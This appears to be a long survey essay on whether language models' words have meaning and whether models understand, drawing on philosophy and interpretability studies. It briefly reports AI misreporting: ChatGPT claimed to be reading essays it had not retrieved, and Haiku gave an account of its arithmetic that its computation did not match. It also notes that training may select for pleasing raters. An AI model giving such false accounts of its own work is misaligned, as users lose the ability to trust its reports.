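Coelho Mollo and Millière's own answer, in the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for a model's internal state to be about something. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of doing so. By grounding, they mean the kind that connects a representation directly to a thing. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that this is the kind at issue but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

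In a blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how a text-only model could meet both conditions. People who live in the world write the training text, so it carries information about the world, as a book carries information about ancient cities for readers who never saw them. Post-training can then supply the selection. If developers reward a model for accurate answers about fruit, training preserves an internal state that carries information about strawberries because that state helps produce those answers.

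The history of selection explains how a state can be wrong. A state whose function is to track strawberries makes an error if, for example, it becomes active when the text is about raspberries. If a state were about whatever activated it, it could never be wrong. The blog post suggests, more tentatively, that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the board, because tracking it improves the model's predictions.

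This account depends heavily on what training rewards. If the people who rate answers about Napoleon can't check them, training may select states for producing answers that raters like, and those states would then have the function of tracking raters' tastes. Automatic checks avoid this problem, but they work better for arithmetic and computer programs than for questions about historical figures. Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that a model's states may stand for things that don't match any human concept.

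A commenter on the post objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept the point about understanding, because they argue only that a model's states can be about things, and they say this doesn't entail having a mind or understanding language.

### Does meaning need an intention?

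Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the outputs of language models are literally meaningless. They hold that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for requiring intentions with ambiguity. In their example, Sita mistakes an object in a window for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They think most people would judge what Sita said to be false. The listeners' natural interpretation would make it true, so Sita's intention must have determined what "bat" meant. They extend this argument to pronouns, to words such as "tall", and finally to all words, because any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages.

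They require only internal states that link words to concepts and steer what the speaker says, not explicit thoughts about meaning. They argue that a language model lacks even these. Its tokens often aren't meaningful units, and "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same type of network can also process proteins or brain scans, without any indication of which kind of data it is processing.

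The point about "bat" holds only for the vector a model starts with, before attention adjusts it. Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that models come to distinguish a word's senses. The random choice of tokens is a better argument. A person who wavers between "sofa" and "couch" will mean the same thing either way, whereas a model's random draw can lead to answers that contradict each other.

Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, though Cappelen and Dever, in more recent work, hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. But Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires such intentions, even in people. If a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake, the contestant loses the point, because the sentence is about rats and is false, even though the contestant never meant to mention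 them. Similarly, a doctor might mean to remind his child about a test at 4pm but send the message to a nurse by mistake. A nurse who then tests a patient at 4pm can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

On their account, which word a speaker has produced depends on the mental process that selected it and on that word's history. This also explains Sita's mistake. She selected the word for the animal, so what she said was false. The aardvark's name is a new word with an old spelling, which is why "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about both the emperor and the pet. A language model selects words through an automatic process that it learned from human text, so its words keep their ordinary meanings. Similarly, a chess program's output counts as chess moves even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

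For words with settled meanings, Stone and Stojnić have the better argument. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a slip of the tongue still depends on a general intention to speak English, but that is far less than the specific intentions their own examples require. Pronouns are a harder case. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. Stone and Stojnić hold that linguistic rules about how sentences connect settle such questions, though they acknowledge that most philosophers of language think a speaker's intention is needed.

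Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why people learn so much from text that, on their view, is meaningless. They say that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote it and choose the interpretation that makes most sense, which gives it an "ersatz" meaning. This makes it awkward to criticise a model for writing something false, because text can be false only if it means something. In 2025, for example, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays, and it wrote that it was reading every word when it had not retrieved them at all.

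### Meaning without understanding

Even if a model's sentences have meaning, the model may not understand them. Krzanowski imagines someone who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. An Egyptologist could read the copy, but it means nothing to the person who made it. A photocopier understands nothing, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because it preserves what Carson wrote.

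Language models compose new sentences, but a system can do this without understanding them, as Searle's Chinese room shows. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton suggests that a model's output is like maps and inscriptions, which have no minds but do have content that people can use and correct. Leighton also distinguishes responding to the norms of language, as a model does when it revises an answer after being challenged, from treating a claim as a commitment one is accountable for.

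Luke can refer to Peano in a text message even though the only thing he thinks he knows about Peano is wrong, so it takes very little to refer to something. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model that writes "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon just as easily. But whether the model understands why Napoleon invaded Russia depends on what it can work out about the invasion, or on how it represents the invasion internally.

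### What images, sound and robot bodies add

Many current models also take in images and sound, and some control robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that none of this is either necessary or sufficient for grounding. A photograph reaches a network as numbers for the colours of its pixels, and a recording as numbers for its sound wave. A model might learn to match captions to patterns of pixels without having any state that is about strawberries rather than just the patterns. Controlling a robot may not provide grounding either. If a language model merely translates "pick the ripe one" into commands for a separate system that controls a robot arm, the arm's movements don't change what the model's states are about.

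Mandelkern and Linzen give an example of reference without the usual senses. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to use it and one day writes, "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that his words refer to things outside the chamber. The example shows that people can refer to things they have never seen or touched. It is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy has a human brain and presumably wants to get out.

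The case for grounding is stronger for newer robot models. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which are trained on a combination of images, language, body positions and movements. If such a robot grips a strawberry too hard, the fruit bruises, and training can change the internal states that led to the grip. The states that remain after training track how soft a strawberry is, because softness affects whether the robot succeeds. This connects them to strawberries more directly than text can. Learning from consequences may also matter for knowledge, as well as for meaning.

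Images and sound also carry details that people seldom write down, such as the exact shape of a strawberry leaf. They add less about Napoleon. A model can examine portraits of him, as historians do, but neither a robot nor a historian can meet him.

### Is consciousness required?

Much of the Chinese Room's force comes from its appeal to conscious experience. Searle knows what it is like to understand an English story, and nothing like that happens when he handles the Chinese characters. He later argued that a mental state can be about something only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. If he is right, a system that could never be conscious has no thoughts about strawberries, however well it tracks them.

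The requirement is most plausible for words about experience. Someone who has never tasted a strawberry is missing part of what people mean by "tastes of strawberries", no matter how many descriptions they have read. Stone and Stojnić have a related complaint about ChatGPT telling Guinzburg that one of her essays was "stunning". People normally use the word this way to express their own response to something they have encountered.

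Lyre thinks that consciousness plays little part in meaning and points to experiments on semantic priming. Typically, a word such as "doctor" appears too briefly for people to notice it, but they still respond faster to "nurse" afterwards. Some processing of meaning is therefore unconscious. But the people in these experiments are conscious and learned their words in the ordinary way, so the results don't show that something without any consciousness could understand a word.

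Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like, and access consciousness, in which information is available to many parts of a mind at once. Masley argues that understanding mostly depends on neither. Where it does depend on consciousness, he thinks access consciousness is enough and that current models can have it. People choose words and apply grammar without being aware of how they do it, which gives his view some support. Krzanowski's copier is fully conscious but can't read a single hieroglyph. This example shows that consciousness is not sufficient for understanding, but it doesn't show that understanding is possible without it.

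The answer may depend on the subject. It is hard to see how anyone could fully understand the taste of strawberries without having tasted one. But a historian who has never been cold or hungry can understand why Napoleon's army collapsed in Russia, which takes a grasp of distance, supplies, disease and weather.

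## What do a model's inner workings show about its understanding?

Chen and colleagues knew which of their two programs held a table and which held a formula because they had invented both. By contrast, training produces the procedures inside a language model, in the form of billions of weights, and researchers then have to work out what the weights do. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, bears most directly on model-based accounts, which locate understanding in what is inside a system. It also matters to people who care only about abilities, because how a model got one answer right affects whether it will get the next one right.

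### Features, connections and circuits

Between rounds of attention, blocks of simple units called neurons combine the information in a token's vector and add associated facts. Just as two numbers can locate a point on a sheet of paper, the several thousand numbers in the vector locate a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Models appear to use directions in this space, which researchers call features, to represent things.

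*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It activates when a text mentions the bridge, in many languages and under many descriptions, or when the model receives a picture of it. Only this bridge activates the feature most strongly, so it isn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

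A feature could be active whenever the Golden Gate Bridge comes up and still have no effect on what the model writes. To test whether it has an effect, researchers amplify or suppress the feature and see whether the output changes. When Anthropic's researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

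A connection is a learned link through which one feature raises or lowers the activity of another. If the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge activates the feature for San Francisco, the model has stored the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. A circuit is a set of components, usually spread over several layers, that together carry out a procedure such as adding two numbers.

Features are hard to find because a model has far more of them than it has neurons. In what is called superposition, the model represents features as directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, so that each interferes only slightly with the rest. As a result, a single neuron may respond to many unrelated things.

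Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, got round this problem by training a second network as a substitute for the neurons in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It was trained to reproduce the neurons' output using 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time. For any prompt, the researchers could then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later ones. They drew the result as an attribution graph, with features as points and contributions as lines. They then kept only the most important lines and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

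For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital. Because a graph describes the substitute model and not Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and test it on Haiku. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku used a memorised association as well as the two-step route.

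### A diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a short case history and asked which one other symptom to ask the patient about. She was 32 years old and 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly high liver enzymes. Haiku's most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure, though the word "preeclampsia" did not appear in the prompt.

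The graph suggested that Haiku represented the disease in reaching its answer, though it could have relied only on associations between words in the prompt and words in the answer. Features for the woman's condition activated features for preeclampsia, with pregnancy contributing most and blood pressure next, and the preeclampsia features activated features for other signs of the disease. Features for rival diagnoses, mainly disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku's top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those rival disorders.

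This is good evidence that Haiku's answer depended on an internal state that stands for preeclampsia, but it doesn't show that Haiku represents why the disease affects eyesight. A student who had memorised each disease's symptoms could get from some symptoms to the disease, and then to its other symptoms, in the same way.

The case was also a textbook one. In another case, a 45-year-old man had been tired and short of breath for a month, and his ankles were swollen. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, a sensible question, but it did so partly because of features for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart), and the man's listed symptoms had barely activated those features. Lindsey and colleagues say that Haiku seems to use many heuristics in parallel, some more clinically sound than others, and that their results are no reason to trust its medical answers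 without a human expert.

### Adding numbers and adding months

Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has two main pathways. One estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a number near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying, which does not appear in the graph.

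The last-digit pathway relies on a memorised table, as LOOK-UP does, but a table of one-digit sums gives the last digit of any sum, however long the numbers are. Haiku also uses this pathway in texts that don't look like arithmetic. The feature for "6 plus 9" became active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", Haiku predicted 1998 instead.

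In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a more general procedure in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. When asked "What month is six months after August?", Llama converts the months into ordinary numbers and adds them to get 8 + 6 = 14, which later layers turn into February. One might have expected it to move round a circle of twelve instead, because language models represent the months in a circle, like the hours on a clock face.

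Llama does the adding in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, and uses the same ones for weekdays, hours and plain sums. These neurons use circles that suit decimal numbers, with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions. On the circle with 5 positions, 14 lands in the same place as 4, 9 and 19. The circle of 2 rules out 9 and 19, which are odd, and the circle of 20 rules out 4.

When Feucht and colleagues switched off the 28 neurons, Llama's accuracy on plain addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they switched off all the other neurons in that layer instead, it fell only to 86%. They also copied internal states from one prompt to another. Copying the state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to produce "February". When they copied the state for a question about months into a plain sum, the model never answered with a month. More than 60% of the time, it gave the number they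 expected or that number plus 100.

Llama sometimes did the addition in a month question correctly but still gave the wrong month. For example, finding the month twenty months after October involves adding 10 and 20 to get 30, then converting 30 to June. When Feucht and colleagues took such questions that Llama got wrong and copied its internal state into a plain sum, the correct total came out in 63% of attempts. They did not work out how Llama converts the total into a month, which is the only step that involves calendars. Their results are therefore much better evidence that Llama has a general grasp of addition than that it understands the months of the year. They also tested only one model, and no questions that count backwards, such as which month comes four months before July.

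### From Othello to Manhattan

A "world model" is an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and how it changes. The best-known early example comes from Othello-GPT, a small network from 2023 that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A move in Othello can turn over many discs at once, so a disc may no longer be the colour it was when it was played. Othello-GPT still produced legal moves, even after openings that the researchers had kept out of its training data.

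To find out how, Li and colleagues used probes, which are small programs trained to read some fact from a network's internal state. Their probes identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with error rates as low as 1.7%, but only by combining the network's numbers in complicated ways. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that much simpler probes worked almost perfectly if they were trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

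Beckmann and Queloz discuss the objection that a probe's success might reflect the skill of whoever built it rather than the model's understanding. Someone who knew what to look for could detect jet streams in the state of a climate model that has no variable for them, yet nobody would say the model understands jet streams. The fact that simple probes work counts against this objection, but the interventions answer it better. When researchers changed a disc in Othello-GPT's internal board from one colour to the other, the network produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. So the network was using the board, at least most of the time. Nanda and colleagues noticed that it seemed to rely on the board less in the last moves of a game, when cruder rules may be enough.

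In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a larger world than Othello's 64-square board. Their street map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They trained networks to predict a taxi's next turn from its starting point, destination and turns so far. One network trained on shortest paths, one on shortest paths with the street lengths varied a little to imitate traffic, and one on random walks. All three chose a legal turn almost every time. A probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the random-walk network with 99% accuracy.

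Vafa and colleagues argue that making legal moves is weak evidence that a model tracks the board. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the board would still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. A test has to check many moves ahead to distinguish a system that tracks the board from one that doesn't.

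They therefore tested whether a network accepted the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. The random-walk network failed this test about half the time. They also drew the map implied by its routes, which included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. Random errors did not seem to be the cause, because adding them to correct routes at the same rate produced a map far closer to the real one. Finally, they forced detours by replacing three-quarters of the network's moves with the legal move it ranked lowest, and only about half of its routes were then valid. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

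Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the random-walk network and found a faithful map, with a feature for almost every intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the network's internal state at least 90% of the time. To check that the network used these features, they "teleported" the taxi by removing the feature for its actual position and adding the feature for a different intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of trials, the network chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position. It never chose that move without the change, and it chose it 8% of the time when they used randomly chosen intersections instead.

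The network also represented streets. When the researchers added the feature for an intersection and then gave the network a legal move, the feature for the correct next intersection grew most in 76.6% of cases and was among the five that grew most in 93.3%. The network represented the direction from the taxi to its destination as well. Without this representation, the taxi kept making legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant places.

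The illegal moves came from the step that locates the taxi on the map. The network packs thousands of intersection features into a small part of its internal space, so they overlap. The signal for the taxi's position is usually strong enough that the overlap doesn't matter. But the test rides were much longer than the training rides, which began nine moves from their destination. When a taxi had made 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination, which almost never happened in training, the signal weakened and the noise grew. The feature for another intersection could then become the most active, and the network would make a turn that was legal there but not where the taxi was.

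Many of these errors are harmless. The network tends to confuse intersections that allow the same legal turns, because their features are similar, and it can usually recover within a few moves.

As a final check, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move. The share of test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on their version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the detours still failed. A smaller network, also trained on random walks, is better evidence that the quality of a network's map doesn't determine how well the network uses it. Its map was about as good, but it made illegal moves a third as often and passed 77.5% of the detour tests.

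The networks trained on other kinds of route did much worse:

| Training routes | Intersections read reliably from the internal state | Streets recovered | Test rides with no illegal move | Detour tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths, varied | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

Vafa and colleagues therefore seem to have been right about the two shortest-path networks, which had learned a compass but no good map. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* reports something similar in other small navigation models. One that learned from exploration built a coordinate system, although it still used a cruder rule for short routes. Those that learned from goal-directed trips kept relying on the list of past directions.

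Even the dispute about the random-walk network is partly about what "recovering a map" means. Vafa and colleagues say a network has recovered a map if the routes it can produce are exactly the valid ones. The random-walk network failed by that definition, regardless of what is found inside it. But its bad routes don't show that it had no accurate map inside.

### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz also take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and they sort the findings into three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when a single feature unites the many ways a thing can appear, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. It has "state-of-the-world" understanding when the connections between its features match those between things in the world. These connections can be fixed, like a stored link between Michael Jordan and basketball, or change with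 the situation, like Othello-GPT's representation of the board. It has principled understanding when it stops relying on separate memorised facts and uses a compact procedure that covers them all.

Their main example of a move towards principled understanding is a small network trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. It memorised its examples and then seemed to stop improving. A researcher left it running while on holiday and returned to find that it could do sums it had never seen. Its internal workings had also become simpler. The network understood more after the holiday on both an ability-based account, because it could do more, and a model-based account, because a procedure had replaced a table of memorised answers.

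Haiku's links between preeclampsia and its symptoms fit the category of state-of-the-world understanding, and Llama's 28 neurons come closer to principled understanding. But a single answer can draw on several kinds of mechanism. Haiku used both a two-step route and a shortcut to reach "Austin", and it added 36 and 59 by combining a memorised table with a rough estimate.

### Sound circuitry in control

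In September 2026 Queloz and Beckmann proposed a definition to deal with this mixture. They say that a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from what they call sound circuitry. Circuitry is sound to the extent that its states match the parts of the subject that matter for the task and the ways those parts depend on one another. The match must not be accidental, and the circuitry must use it in a way that would reliably give correct answers if nothing else interfered.

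The definition has four conditions, and a model can fail at any of them.

- The circuitry must be present. The shortest-path taxi networks had no good map to use.
- The case must recruit it, meaning activate it. Some of the arithmetic rules that researchers have found in Llama-3 work only for certain ranges of numbers and stay inactive outside them.
- The case must recruit it correctly. On long rides, the random-walk network used an accurate map but applied it to the wrong intersection.
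- It must be in control of the output. Researchers found a circuit that correctly judges whether an argument is logically valid, but other mechanisms that respond to whether the premises are plausible can outweigh it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument that starts from "All apples are vegetations".

These failures can look identical in a model's output, but they need different remedies. If the circuitry is missing, the model probably needs more pretraining. If it is present but inactive, misapplied or outweighed, post-training may be enough. In one set of tests on balancing brackets, researchers raised a model's accuracy from roughly zero to nearly 100% by amplifying reliable mechanisms it already had. Sometimes it is enough to let the model write out more intermediate steps.

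Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the model's circuitry is. Hold is how reliably the model uses that circuitry correctly and the circuitry determines the output. In this sense, the random-walk taxi network understands Manhattan's streets deeply, but its hold is weak on long rides. A program that always applied a crude rule would have a shallow understanding with a firm hold, yet it and the taxi network could both get three-quarters of their answers right.

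A claim that a model understands something needs to specify the cases and conditions it covers. A model may show understanding in one task but not in another, since models can explain a concept correctly and still fail to apply it.

### Two tempting mistakes

Queloz and Beckmann first warn against the localisation fallacy. Researchers commit it when they find the circuit that a model uses for a task, see that it is inactive in some other cases, and conclude that the model doesn't understand what it is doing in those cases. But the model may have another circuit that does the job just as well. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which they cite, searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections sufficient for a task, then searched again while discouraging the reuse of connections it had already found. Twenty searches found several sufficient circuits with little overlap.

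The other mistake, the heuristic exclusion fallacy, is to conclude that an answer involved no understanding because a crude shortcut helped produce it. With people this is often a fair inference. If a pupil adds whenever a problem contains the word "more", the teacher has good reason to doubt that the pupil understands the problem. But in its addition, Haiku gets the right answer by combining the last digit with a crude estimate, "near 92", that would be useless alone.

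Shortcuts can still cause the errors they seem likely to cause. Researchers trained GPT-2 to sort film reviews into positive and negative. It did well, but it relied partly on the names of actors who happened to appear mostly in positive or negative reviews. Swapping one name for another often reversed its classification, and no other pathway in the model made up for the shortcut's mistakes.

Avoiding both fallacies makes it harder to show that a model doesn't understand something. If an inactive circuit doesn't count against understanding because another may do the same job, and a shortcut doesn't because other pathways may correct it, a defender of the model can always say that researchers haven't looked hard enough. The definition does allow negative verdicts, as in the shortest-path taxi and film review cases, but those involved small networks doing narrow tasks. In a large model, researchers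 are more likely to find sound circuitry where it exists than to establish that there is none.

### How far the evidence reaches

Most of this evidence comes from small models or artificial tasks. The taxi network is an enlarged GPT-2, a design from 2019, and its world has a fixed set of intersections where nothing unexpected happens. Llama-3.1-8B is tiny by current standards. Haiku was a commercial product, but a lightweight one, and it is now more than two years old. Queloz and Beckmann reply that results from small models show what this kind of network can learn, and that larger models tend to generalise better. They add that researchers can find out how a model does one type of task without explaining the entire model. Their reply is reasonable but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't show whether a particular model has formed sound circuitry for a particular task.

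Studies of larger models give less detail. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* examined five models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and mapped roughly where each stores knowledge about symptoms, diseases and drugs. Llama 3.3 processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. Such a map can't show whether the model gets from symptoms to a diagnosis in a sensible way.

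The explanations are partial even in Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes that capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs lump together as error whatever the substitute network fails to reproduce, and they take Haiku's attention patterns as given. If the successful quarter is mainly cases where the model works in a way people find easy to follow, the examples may make the model look more orderly than it is.

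One of these problems, the reliance on substitute networks, may be getting smaller. Researchers built the substitutes because they believed single neurons were too muddled to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as compact as circuits made of a substitute's features, and presents a method for tracing circuits directly through the neurons.

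Two of the 28 neurons in Llama's addition circuit track whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just those two, Llama's predictions shifted towards neighbouring answers. If single neurons are generally this easy to interpret, researchers can study a model's own parts instead of a substitute that could introduce errors. They would still have to work out how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer.

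### Whether to call it understanding

A deflationist can accept all these findings and still deny that they show understanding. On this view, a language model is a mathematical function that turns text into probabilities, its circuits are part of that function, and "pattern-matching" adequately describes what it does.

Queloz and Beckmann answer with an argument from trust. They imagine a doctor who has asked a model about a puzzling case and must decide whether to rely on its unexpected diagnosis. The mathematical description doesn't help her, because it applies equally to good answers and absurd ones. If all of the model's answers are pattern-matching, she needs to know which kind of pattern produced this one.

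A doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis could check its test scores, but a model can score 95% by using shortcuts that fail on unusual patients. She could check how it did on similar cases, but which cases count as similar depends on the cause of the illness, which she is trying to find out. So she has to ask about the process behind the answer, including whether the diagnosis would change if the facts that matter changed, whether it would stay the same if the case were reworded without changing its meaning, and whether it fits with what the model says about the disease's course and treatment. Philosophers have used these same questions to explain what understanding is. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that anyone who has to decide which outputs to trust will reintroduce the concept of understanding, whether or not they use the word.

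The argument works well against people who say that it makes no difference how a model reaches its answers. It is less decisive against a determined deflationist, who can reply that an engineer deciding which readings from a faulty pressure gauge to trust also studies how the gauge works, without asking what it understands. "Reliable mechanism" seems to describe both the gauge and the model. But a gauge measures one quantity under conditions that its makers foresaw, while people ask a language model about cases that nobody anticipated. To be trustworthy in those cases, the model has to track how the parts of a subject depend on one another, which is very close to what "understanding" ordinarily means. This will not persuade someone who thinks that understanding requires conscious experience, because no finding about circuits addresses that requirement.

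The doctor also can't run the tests that would answer her questions directly. Attribution graphs require specialists and access to a model's internals, and she has only the text on her screen. Queloz and Beckmann hope that companies will one day certify, in the reports they publish with new models, that sound circuitry governs particular tasks. Until then, she can change a detail that should alter the diagnosis, or reword one without changing its medical meaning, and see whether the model's diagnosis changes.

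## What can tests of behaviour show about understanding?

Most people who use a language model can't look inside it, so they have to judge it by its answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would always answer sensibly but, he argued, would have no intelligence.

### A machine that answers from a table

Block's programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, keeping only those in which one side's remarks are all sensible. They might give that side a personality by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random one of the stored conversations that begin with it and types the second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine picks again from the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth, and so on.

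The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the programmer who thought of the pun deserves the credit. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he is intelligent. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

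The table would have to be enormous. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, with about 100 sentences in an hour's conversation. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber used the laws of physics to calculate the longest test that a machine using such a table could pass. Shieber's 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, puts the limit at a few seconds.

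Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable exception refutes a definition. Such an exception counts much less against the view that sensible answers are evidence of intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports a reply of this kind from Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who hold that Turing needed his claim to be true only in the actual world, where no such table could exist.

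McDermott also doubts that the table would be unintelligent. If scientists had a working computer model of a mind, they could use it to fill in the table, without any programmers inventing replies. McDermott argues that the table would then be an optimised version of the model, and that we should credit it with whatever mental states we credit to the model. Block could answer that the intelligence still belongs to the original model, just as the pun belongs to the programmer.

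A real language model can't store a reply to every possible conversation, so when it handles a new one sensibly, it must be using some more general procedure. That procedure may still be crude. Block suggests a more practical machine, with a few stored conversations and tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. Weizenbaum's program searched for key words, so a user who mentioned their father might be asked what else came to mind when they thought of him. Even so, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

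### New, altered and counterfactual questions

A tester can detect a table by asking about something that isn't in it, such as a fall of 2.5 seconds. The small network that learned clock arithmetic is a real example. It had already memorised its training sums, so only its answers to new sums could show that it had learned a general method.

Even tests that use new questions can mislead. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that this kind of network can keep getting new sums wrong after it has formed a general method, because the memorised answers still interfere. A tester at that stage would wrongly conclude that the network had no general method.

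Testers can also alter a familiar question. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about one such test, which used letter puzzles. If ABC becomes ABE, for example, then MNO becomes MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles like this. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then reordered the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

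Repeating the altered test with a counting tool would help settle this. If the models' scores recovered, counting was probably the problem, and if they didn't, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation would be more plausible.

### Potemkin understanding

Examiners ask only a few of the questions they could ask about a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that this works with people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a couple of questions will reveal the mistake.

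To make this exact, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives each relevant piece of text a 1 if it fits the concept and a 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold, right or wrong. A "keystone" set S is a minimal set of examples with this property:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

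No person with a mistaken interpretation gets all of S right. But a model's interpretation comes from a different set, F_l, which may include mistakes that no person would make. A model that gets all of S right but has the wrong interpretation has "Potemkin understanding", named after the villages that were only façades.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams designed for people are valid tests of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. Their definitions show that humanlike misunderstanding is sufficient for an exam to be valid, but not that it is necessary. An exam could happen to catch a model's inhuman mistakes, and examiners who knew a model's typical mistakes could write questions to catch them. Mancoridis and colleagues also accept that a model scoring 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same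 source, but it doesn't follow that the model can use the concepts elsewhere.

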